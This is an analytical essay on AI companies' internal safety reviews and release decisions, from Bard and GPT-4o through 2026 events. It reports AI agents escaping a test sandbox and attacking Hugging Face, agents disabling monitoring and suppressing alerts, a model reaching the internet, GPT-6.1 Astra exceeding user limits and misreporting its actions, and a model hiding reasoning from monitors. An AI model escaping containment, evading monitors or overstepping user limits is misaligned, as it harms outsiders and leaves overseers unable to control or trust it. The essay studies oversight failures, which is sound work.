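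Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about adding the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing too soon. On that evidence, Microsoft knew of the warning and chose to launch anyway. How Bing's chatbot, Sydney, behaved that month suggests this was a poor judgement.

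### What Altman said about the board's approvals

Two further disputes concern what Altman told colleagues about the DSB. Keach Hagey reported the first in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner only had to ask for the supporting documents to find that the DSB had approved just one. Hagey does not say whether OpenAI released the other two without approval.

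The second dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

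Murati's account had appeared in an internal memo before it reached a court. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, wrote the 52-page memo to the independent directors, who dismissed Altman that November and reinstated him within days. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and its former general counsel. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, all the screenshots in the section came from Murati. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He testified that at the time he "thought I knew it", and that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is.

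McCauley gave similar testimony, according to a trial report on SarkariForms, but she was one of the directors who received the memo and may have been repeating it. Three people gave the court similar accounts, which may all rest on one person's conversations.

The accounts also conflict on whether a review took place. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, as Piedmont Exedra reported. That claim does not fit Murati's testimony. OpenAI's lawyers rejected the lawsuit's allegations in general terms, and the jury sided with Altman and the company, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit business, so the verdict did not settle what Altman had told Murati.

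If Murati is right, this was at most an attempted bypass. Altman might also have misunderstood Kwon. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Murati testified to a wider pattern of Altman saying one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. Such a pattern would make it more likely that he lied in this case, but wouldn't prove it.

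The dispute arose because somebody relayed a legal opinion by word of mouth. If OpenAI had required a written waiver in Kwon's name, giving his reason for thinking the review unnecessary, Murati could have read it and the directors would not have needed 52 pages of screenshots.

### The edited risk assessment of Google's Bard

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT and the new Bing. Its Responsible Innovation group was supposed to review new AI products against the company's published principles. In April, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in The New York Times that two reviewers in the group thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and had recommended against releasing it.

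Two people told the newspaper that the group's director, Jen Gennai, then changed the reviewers' document, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks. Gennai answered that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to go ahead because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks the reviewers had missed.

Later that month, Davey Alba and Julia Love reported in a second Bloomberg article that Gennai had overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready. Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the list of risks and sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who decided on a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. In February, an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" on an internal message board and asked the company not to launch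 it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post.

If the newspaper's sources are right, a manager suppressed a known objection by removing it before the document reached the decision-makers. If Gennai is right, the reviewers had gone beyond their job, and she gave the leaders a longer list of risks than they would otherwise have seen. Editing a report is not suspicious in itself, since correcting reports is a large part of a manager's work.

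Gennai defended removing the recommendation by saying that reviewers had no authority to make one. But the leaders could then have received a full list of risks without learning that the two people who had studied them most closely would have stopped the launch. The page that Thiokol faxed to NASA similarly left out its engineers' opposition.

If the rules had required dissent to be recorded, Gennai could have corrected every assumption she thought was wrong and attached the original document. The leaders might well have launched Bard anyway, since it was a chatbot with a disclaimer, open at first only to people in the US and Britain who joined a waiting list, and the harm it could do was fairly limited. The disagreement would then have been an ordinary one about risk, with no argument over what happened to the document.

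### GPT-4o and the time to test

By the time OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4o in spring 2024, it had put in writing what review was required. *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (Tong) describes the first version of the company's framework, from December 2023, which already divided the work between an advisory group, executives and the board.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that safety staff felt pressure to rush new safety tests to meet the launch date leaders had set. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

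A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team agreed that the tests took place within a single week. The representative said that the team had enough time to complete them and the full support of top executives. But the representative also said that this was not the best way to do the tests and that the company was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the launch had been stressful but that the company had not cut corners.

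That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had nine days and worked up to 20 hours a day, without time to double-check their results. It also reported that an analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, or the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI maintained that the model had been safe to release under its framework. Its system card, published in August, rated GPT-4o as a borderline "medium" risk for persuasion, a level at which the framework allowed release.

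The pressure affected the lowest level of the chain, where staff had less time to find problems. The review still took place, so it was not bypassed, and there is no good evidence that a manager weakened a finding on the way up. But an executive might have read an accurate, complete summary of that week's results and still have known too little. If the Journal is right, the sign-off also came before an important result existed.

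Reports of shorter tests continued, usually with GPT-4 as the comparison. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reports that OpenAI hired 50 academics and experts to attack GPT-4 over six months. One of them, chemical engineering professor Andrew White, used it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. In April 2025 the same newspaper reported that staff and outside groups now had just days to test OpenAI's latest models, and that some testers of the forthcoming o3 had less than a week. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

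OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This answer is reasonable, though limited. A week of automated tests on thousands of computers may be as good as six months of occasional attacks by 50 people, and testers of a later model already know many of the questions to ask.

Automation helps most with faults that are rare but easy to recognise. If a fault appears in one session in 1,000, testers who run 500 sessions have a 39% chance of seeing it at least once, and testers who run 3,000 have a 95% chance. A machine can run the extra sessions overnight. Automation helps much less with a danger nobody has thought to look for, like the one White found by using his own expertise. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview had the same limitation.

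The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI ran some safety tests on earlier versions of a model, then trained it further before release. An unnamed former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the tested versions were basically identical to the released ones. That may be true, but someone would have to compare them before a sign-off on a tested version could cover the released one.

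### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It praised terrible business plans, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, the longer of which, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, is the most detailed account any major AI company had then given of a release decision that it regretted. By that account, events went as follows:

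1. Staff combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on whether users had given its answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Each change had looked useful alone. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.
2. Automated tests gave generally good results. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
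3. Expert testers talked to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style.
4. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people. They seemed to like it.
5. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' unease alone. It chose to release it, and finished doing so on Friday 25 April.
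6. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI called its decision "the wrong call". By its account, the concern reached the decision-makers, who considered it but gave more weight to other evidence, so none of the three failures occurred.

The testers lost the argument because they had only a qualitative impression that something was off, while the other side had favourable A/B results. But people tend to enjoy flattery, so a flattering model should do well in a test of what users like. The favourable result was roughly what anyone would expect whether the update was good or sycophantic, so it should have counted for very little against the testers' suspicion.

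OpenAI had also trained the model partly on user approval, through the thumbs-up reward, so it was checking the update with a signal closely related to the one that had caused the fault. This is a common-mode error like those Downer describes in aircraft, and a second A/B test with ten times as many users would have repeated it. The expert testers were the only reviewers who judged the model by a different standard.

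OpenAI's account appears incomplete. The company wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on tests. But Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had thought the update too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in its praise. Employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

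Both statements could be true if the Slack discussion was separate from the formal tests, or if the testers reported their worry in vaguer terms. But a specific complaint about flattery would then have become "slightly off" by the time it reached the people making the decision. That would be a loss of information, much like the invented tester's 25% becoming 3%. It would also change the lesson, because a company whose testers have only a vague feeling needs better tests, while one whose testers know exactly what is wrong needs to write down what they tell it.

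OpenAI changed its rules within a week. It said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer to try updates early, and announce even small changes.

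The first of these rules is the most important because it lets a tester's judgement stop a release without quantitative evidence. It could also give a few people's taste too much power, since testers had apparently been uneasy about tone and style, which many harmless updates will also change. OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who decides whether an objection counts. The new rule is also not part of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised the same month and whose tracked capabilities did not include flattery.

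### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on harmful chatbot rules that Meta had signed off on. This dispute was about the approval itself, whereas in the others somebody tried to stop or slow a release. The document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. It allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, though it ruled out describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed them to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

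According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The company removed the examples about children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesperson, Andy Stone, said they were wrong and inconsistent with Meta's policies. Stone also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

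Nobody bypassed this review, and the people who approved the document could see the passages. Each department may have read the parts that concerned it and trusted the others with the rest, as the theory of social shirking predicts. Or the reviewers may have read the examples and accepted them, perhaps because the document described what was allowed and not what was desirable. Stone's word "erroneous" suggests the first possibility, but Meta did not explain how so many people approved the error.

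An earlier report makes the second possibility more plausible. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors, and reported that staff in several departments had raised concerns. Meta dismissed the newspaper's tests as manufactured and unlike normal use, but said it had added safeguards. Either the staff concerns never reached the people in charge of the standards, or they did and Meta made a judgement that it later disowned.

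A mistake in a standard does more damage than a mistake about one model. A tester who found a Meta chatbot flirting with a child would have recorded a pass, because Meta's rules allowed it. Requiring more sign-offs before release would not have helped, because later reviewers would have started from that pass and applied the same rules.

### What press reports and post-mortems can establish

The best-established facts in these cases are those that a company confirmed against its own interest. Microsoft admitted the Indian test after denying it, Meta acknowledged that the standards were genuine, and OpenAI's representative agreed that the GPT-4o tests had fitted into a week. Reporters had found each of these facts first. Press reports are good evidence that something happened, particularly when a document exists.

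The sources give weaker evidence about why it happened. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people for The New Yorker's investigation of Altman. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had found no single smoking gun, only many smaller episodes that formed a pattern. The number of interviews is reassuring, but colleagues share stories, and Sutskever's memo shows how easily several people can come to believe one person's account. Sources also have motives. Murati and Musk both now run competing AI companies. But Murati testified under threat of perjury, which gives her answer more weight than an anonymous quotation about Bard.

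A company writing about its own mistake can explain things that few outsiders could discover, such as how a thumbs-up reward weakened another training signal. But it decides what to include, and it usually writes only after the public has noticed the failure. OpenAI had little choice about explaining a fault that millions of people had seen, but no similar reason to describe any update that its testers disliked but that proved harmless. Such cases would show how often testers' unease is worth acting on.

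Successful reviews rarely make the news, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often reviews fail at Google, Meta or OpenAI. OpenAI appears most often partly because many of its former employees have talked and Musk's lawyers obtained many of its records.

The most useful missing evidence is usually a small, specific record. For Bard, it is the reviewers' document before and after Gennai's edits. For OpenAI's 2025 update, it is whatever the decision-maker read on the day of the decision. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether that person saw the testers' own comments or a line about them in a summary.

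## Staff warnings and release decisions at AI companies in 2026

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, the executives ignored the warning so that they could meet release deadlines. The full reprint in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, includes the executives' reply that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time.

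Only part of this account rests on documents. The reporters saw messages in which the employees described their worry, and others in which staff asked about vulnerabilities in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Unnamed workers said that OpenAI added no security protocols and that it dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly. The reporters did not identify the executives who replied. Employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, but the article does not connect either man to the emails.

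OpenAI replied in general terms, and the Times quotes no denial of the emails. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

Some of those outside researchers remember a slower response, and their accounts are firmer evidence because they gave their names. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. In a Slack message that the Times saw, Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. Its report stalled in the official programme until one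 of its analysts wrote to Stuckey and to friends at OpenAI, who responded quickly. These cases concern ordinary software security rather than a model's release, but a formal channel that works only for people with friends inside the company is not much use to a stranger or a junior employee.

If the Times is right about the emails, the executives heard the concern in the employees' own words and overruled it. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees for writing. There may also have been no review to bypass. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during a model's development, as opposed to its deployment, only once the model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI had not placed any model at that level before August 2026. The employees could object to how the tests were run, but they could not point to a required checkpoint that the tests had failed to pass.

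### Was it a warning about the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California later alleged in a complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

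The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, the kind of work the two employees had written about. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company had concentrated its monitoring on models that staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, but had not monitored all other runs in which a model could use tools.

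On 1 September OpenAI added that tests it ran after the incident suggested the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented it. The company offered this as reassurance about those products, but it also implies that OpenAI already had effective protections and was not using them where its agents were practising attacks.

It is still unclear whether the employees' warning anticipated this breach. Their emails, as reported, were about monitoring, but the isolation of the test environment failed first. It also isn't public whether they named this test, this environment or these models. A warning that monitoring is inadequate can be correct without predicting any particular accident.

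Better monitoring would also have helped only if someone acted on the alerts. OpenAI's August rules tell staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 20 September, another model in training got round its restrictions and reached the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, the run continued for about five times as long as allowed.

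The employees identified a real weakness, which OpenAI later acknowledged and spent heavily to fix. With more monitoring, the company would probably have noticed the July breakout sooner, but whether it would have prevented the breach is unknown. Hindsight is also a problem here, as it is with the Challenger record. Executives at a company of this size must receive many complaints about security, and nobody has counted how many warned of problems that never occurred.

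### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before they attacked Hugging Face (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His allegation goes further than the Times because, if true, it means OpenAI had warnings from its own systems as well as from its staff. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

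Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by misleading people about how safely it tests its models, and that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents in internal use had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

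According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company would find this number hard to dispute because it comes from its own reports to Bonta's office, but it is not a count of attacks on outsiders. Bonta attributes the incidents to an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which he infers from the incidents.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. The employees' emails could matter a great deal to that accusation, because a company whose executives read about a weakness and went ahead can hardly say it merely overlooked it.

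OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. It also says that since July it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's office says the company has left detailed questions unanswered.

The fines would be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant and has named two so far, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, they would owe $400,000 in total. It would cost OpenAI far more if a court ordered it to change how it tests its models or to give up any profits from the practices.

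Bonta also helped design part of the review chain. His 2025 agreement with OpenAI requires a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The two claims, as reported, are about misleading statements and unsafe testing, not whether that committee did its work.

### Three dismissals

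Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which examined OpenAI's records of the incident with another research group, Redwood Research. In a letter to OpenAI the month before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had pointed to signs that the company may have limited this audit.

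Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives both sides. OpenAI says the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It describes a pattern of violations but has not published the details. The researchers describe the reasons they heard as follows:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Talking to METR, he wrote, was his job.
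- Balesni says the company told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property.
- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it did not do.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that all three fired employees broke its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

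On 8 October the three published a four-page letter asking OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

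The request about monitoring concerns the evidence that any sign-off depends on. OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers thought OpenAI's new model, Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text. If that continues, testers and monitors will have less to read. The three deny being the source of a press report on the subject.

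It is hard to say whether this was suppression. The timing is suspicious because all three researchers had publicly expressed alarm shortly before OpenAI dismissed them, and two had investigated the company's worst incident, which had happened only months earlier. But people who work on AI safety at OpenAI express alarm fairly often, so almost any dismissal from those teams would follow a warning. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of criticism. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

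In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, so the researchers were at least partly mistaken to fear that it would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements provide less access than Altman had promised.

OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish details about former staff, but it could still give the three a written explanation, which they could publish or keep private. For the staff who remain, the more useful request in their letter is for OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Employees whose job includes answering an auditor's questions need to know in advance which answers could get them dismissed. Without such a rule, staff may say less, even if the dismissals were justified.

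OpenAI had earlier fired a senior safety executive who opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". In both disputes, the public can see the objection and the dismissal but not the investigation between them. A court could order OpenAI to produce its records of the investigation.

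### The Preparedness team and a resignation

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, while OpenAI says the team still exists in a new form. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) finds that the two sides agree on the new arrangement and disagree partly over how to describe it. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, and report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the Preparedness team since February, now works on AI that improves itself.

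There is a reasonable case for the change. People can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and specialists who sit beside the engineers may notice problems earlier. But the people who judge the risks now work closer to those who want to launch the model, and may come to share their incentives. There may also be nobody below Jain who sees how modest findings in different subjects add up. The timing did not help OpenAI's case either, because the change came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and in the same month that Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left.

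David Robinson criticised OpenAI more broadly in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay he published in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

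Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and improving the safeguards as problems appear. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted by Asianet Newsable, and that the failures grow with the models. According to a long Chinese paraphrase of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he also said that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down.

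Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but found this next to impossible because everything moved so fast. Unlike the two employees in the Times, who had a specific concern that executives turned down, Robinson was concerned about the pace itself, and a review chain has no step at which anyone can raise that. Each launch may pass its own review while launches become too frequent for anyone to learn from the last one.

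The essay is a signed opinion from a well-placed witness, so it is good evidence of how the work felt from inside. It is weaker evidence about any particular release because his complaint, as reported, is about haste, not an altered or ignored document. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both in the previous two months.

### The pause over Astra

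On 6 August OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

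OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

The pause is evidence that a bad result can stop work. OpenAI acted because it "could not rule out" the danger, a standard that puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. NASA's managers reversed that burden the night before Challenger's launch. Almost everything known about the pause comes from OpenAI, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said the company had informed the administration of its plan to delay the model.

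How much credit the review chain deserves depends on what caused the pause, and OpenAI has given different explanations. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and the company's announcement that day also said the two-week pause followed the incident.

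Both causes probably contributed. The restrictions on Astra followed directly from the test result, and OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the attack. The wider training pause seems to have resulted at least as much from the breach. If so, only the restrictions show the review chain catching a danger in advance, because OpenAI paused training after its agents had already broken into someone else's systems, as most companies would have done.

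On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release and called Astra its most aligned model. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off. But Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out simulated attacks on the software supply chain without authorisation. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests put the model in different situations, but an executive who had seen only the first result would have had a more favourable view of Astra than one who had seen both.

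### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model it had planned to launch in October. Jain explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, researchers found the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

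The model was also less reliable at telling users what it had done, much like the coding model in the invented example. This fault helped stop the launch, even though OpenAI's framework does not track it and so did not clearly require the company to stop.

The decision also fits OpenAI's promise, made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to let behavioural problems block a launch. It suggests that the company kept this promise at least once, at some disadvantage to itself. OpenAI announced the cancellation just before its annual developer conference, where it usually has new products to show (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

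A company that wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra could reasonably have presented the same results as progress, because the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", in which a model gives up before it has finished. Jain said it remained difficult to make a model that persists through obstacles but stops at the limit of what the user has allowed.

Still, OpenAI cancelled the launch in an unusual month. Eight days earlier, a different model had reached the internet from a training run, and OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models. That stop lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. California was already investigating the company. In those weeks, launching a model known to exceed its authority would have been a commercial risk as well as a safety risk. OpenAI has not published the test figures behind the cancellation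 in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the same results would have stopped a launch in a quieter month.

OpenAI cancelled the release to customers but continued to work on the underlying model. Jain said that the company sets a particularly high bar for releasing models to users. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Who raised the findings, and who decided

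OpenAI has not named the people who first raised concerns in either case. It credits "internal evaluations" and "expert assessments" for the August pause. The Times and the Journal attribute the GPT-6.1 Astra findings to the company's researchers. So the findings came from the bottom of the chain, but nobody outside the company knows how many people objected at first, whether anyone resisted them or how long the argument took.

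It is just as unclear who made the decisions. The Next Web noted in August that OpenAI had not disclosed who decided to slow Astra down. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, presented the new safeguards to reporters. Jain spoke for the cancellation. These public roles do not establish who made the decisions, and the framework leaves the final word to the CEO or a delegate.

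OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September mention neither the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nor the Safety and Security Committee. This is weak evidence that the SAG was left out. It probably took part, because the framework makes it responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. The SAG may have advised a pause that research leaders did not want, and the CEO may have accepted its advice. Or the research leaders may have decided on the pause themselves, with the SAG confirming it afterwards. The sign-off chain restrained the company only in the first case. In the second, the pause depended on the leaders' own willingness to stop, which their successors might not share.

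According to 华尔街见闻, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the SSC on 9 September, before the cancellation, and wrote that rapid progress carried a real risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near future. He had the expertise to question a technical summary, and his concern gave him a reason to do so. It is not known whether the committee discussed GPT-6.1 Astra.

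### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. The Times reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed cases in which their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, says that in August Meta attributed one case to an error by an independent testing company. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs.

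No comparable emails from staff at the other three companies, warning of problems beforehand, appear to have become public. Their executives may have listened more carefully, or their employees may have been less willing to talk to reporters. The disclosures are consistent with either explanation. They support OpenAI's point that these failures are common in the industry, but they can't show whether ignored warnings are common too.

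Most public objections at Anthropic have come from people who resigned. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left in February and wrote that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). Jacob Coxon, another researcher, resigned in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month reported his view that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* notes that nobody can test predictions like Coxon's. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to a resignation at Anthropic that matches Coxon's.

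Both men signed their names and gave up good jobs, so there is little reason to doubt that they meant what they said. But according to the reports, neither named a release that went ahead over a specific objection. Their resignations are evidence that some of Anthropic's safety staff lost confidence in the direction of the company or the industry, a problem that reviews of individual models are not designed to address.

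Staff have also objected together without leaving. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July, after the Hugging Face attack, calling for the ability to slow down the most advanced development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Wang later put the number of signatories at nearly 1,400 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at those companies. This is one of the few counts of staff opinion, but it measures support for a general policy, and people more readily sign a letter that their employer endorses than one it opposes.

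On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Axios said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

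The Axios report relies on unnamed sources, and "many" could mean thirty people or three thousand. Its substance is more credible because neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's last point matters to anyone who considers internal use the cautious choice. OpenAI's staged review, for instance, includes publishing a system card when a model goes to customers. According to a statement Mowshowitz quotes, the company's outside assessors will start with models in training and internal use, so outsiders will see something of that stage too. But a company that uses a model only internally may never publish a system card for it, even though the model works with the company's source code and staff.

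## What outside assessors have found, and proposals for independent boards

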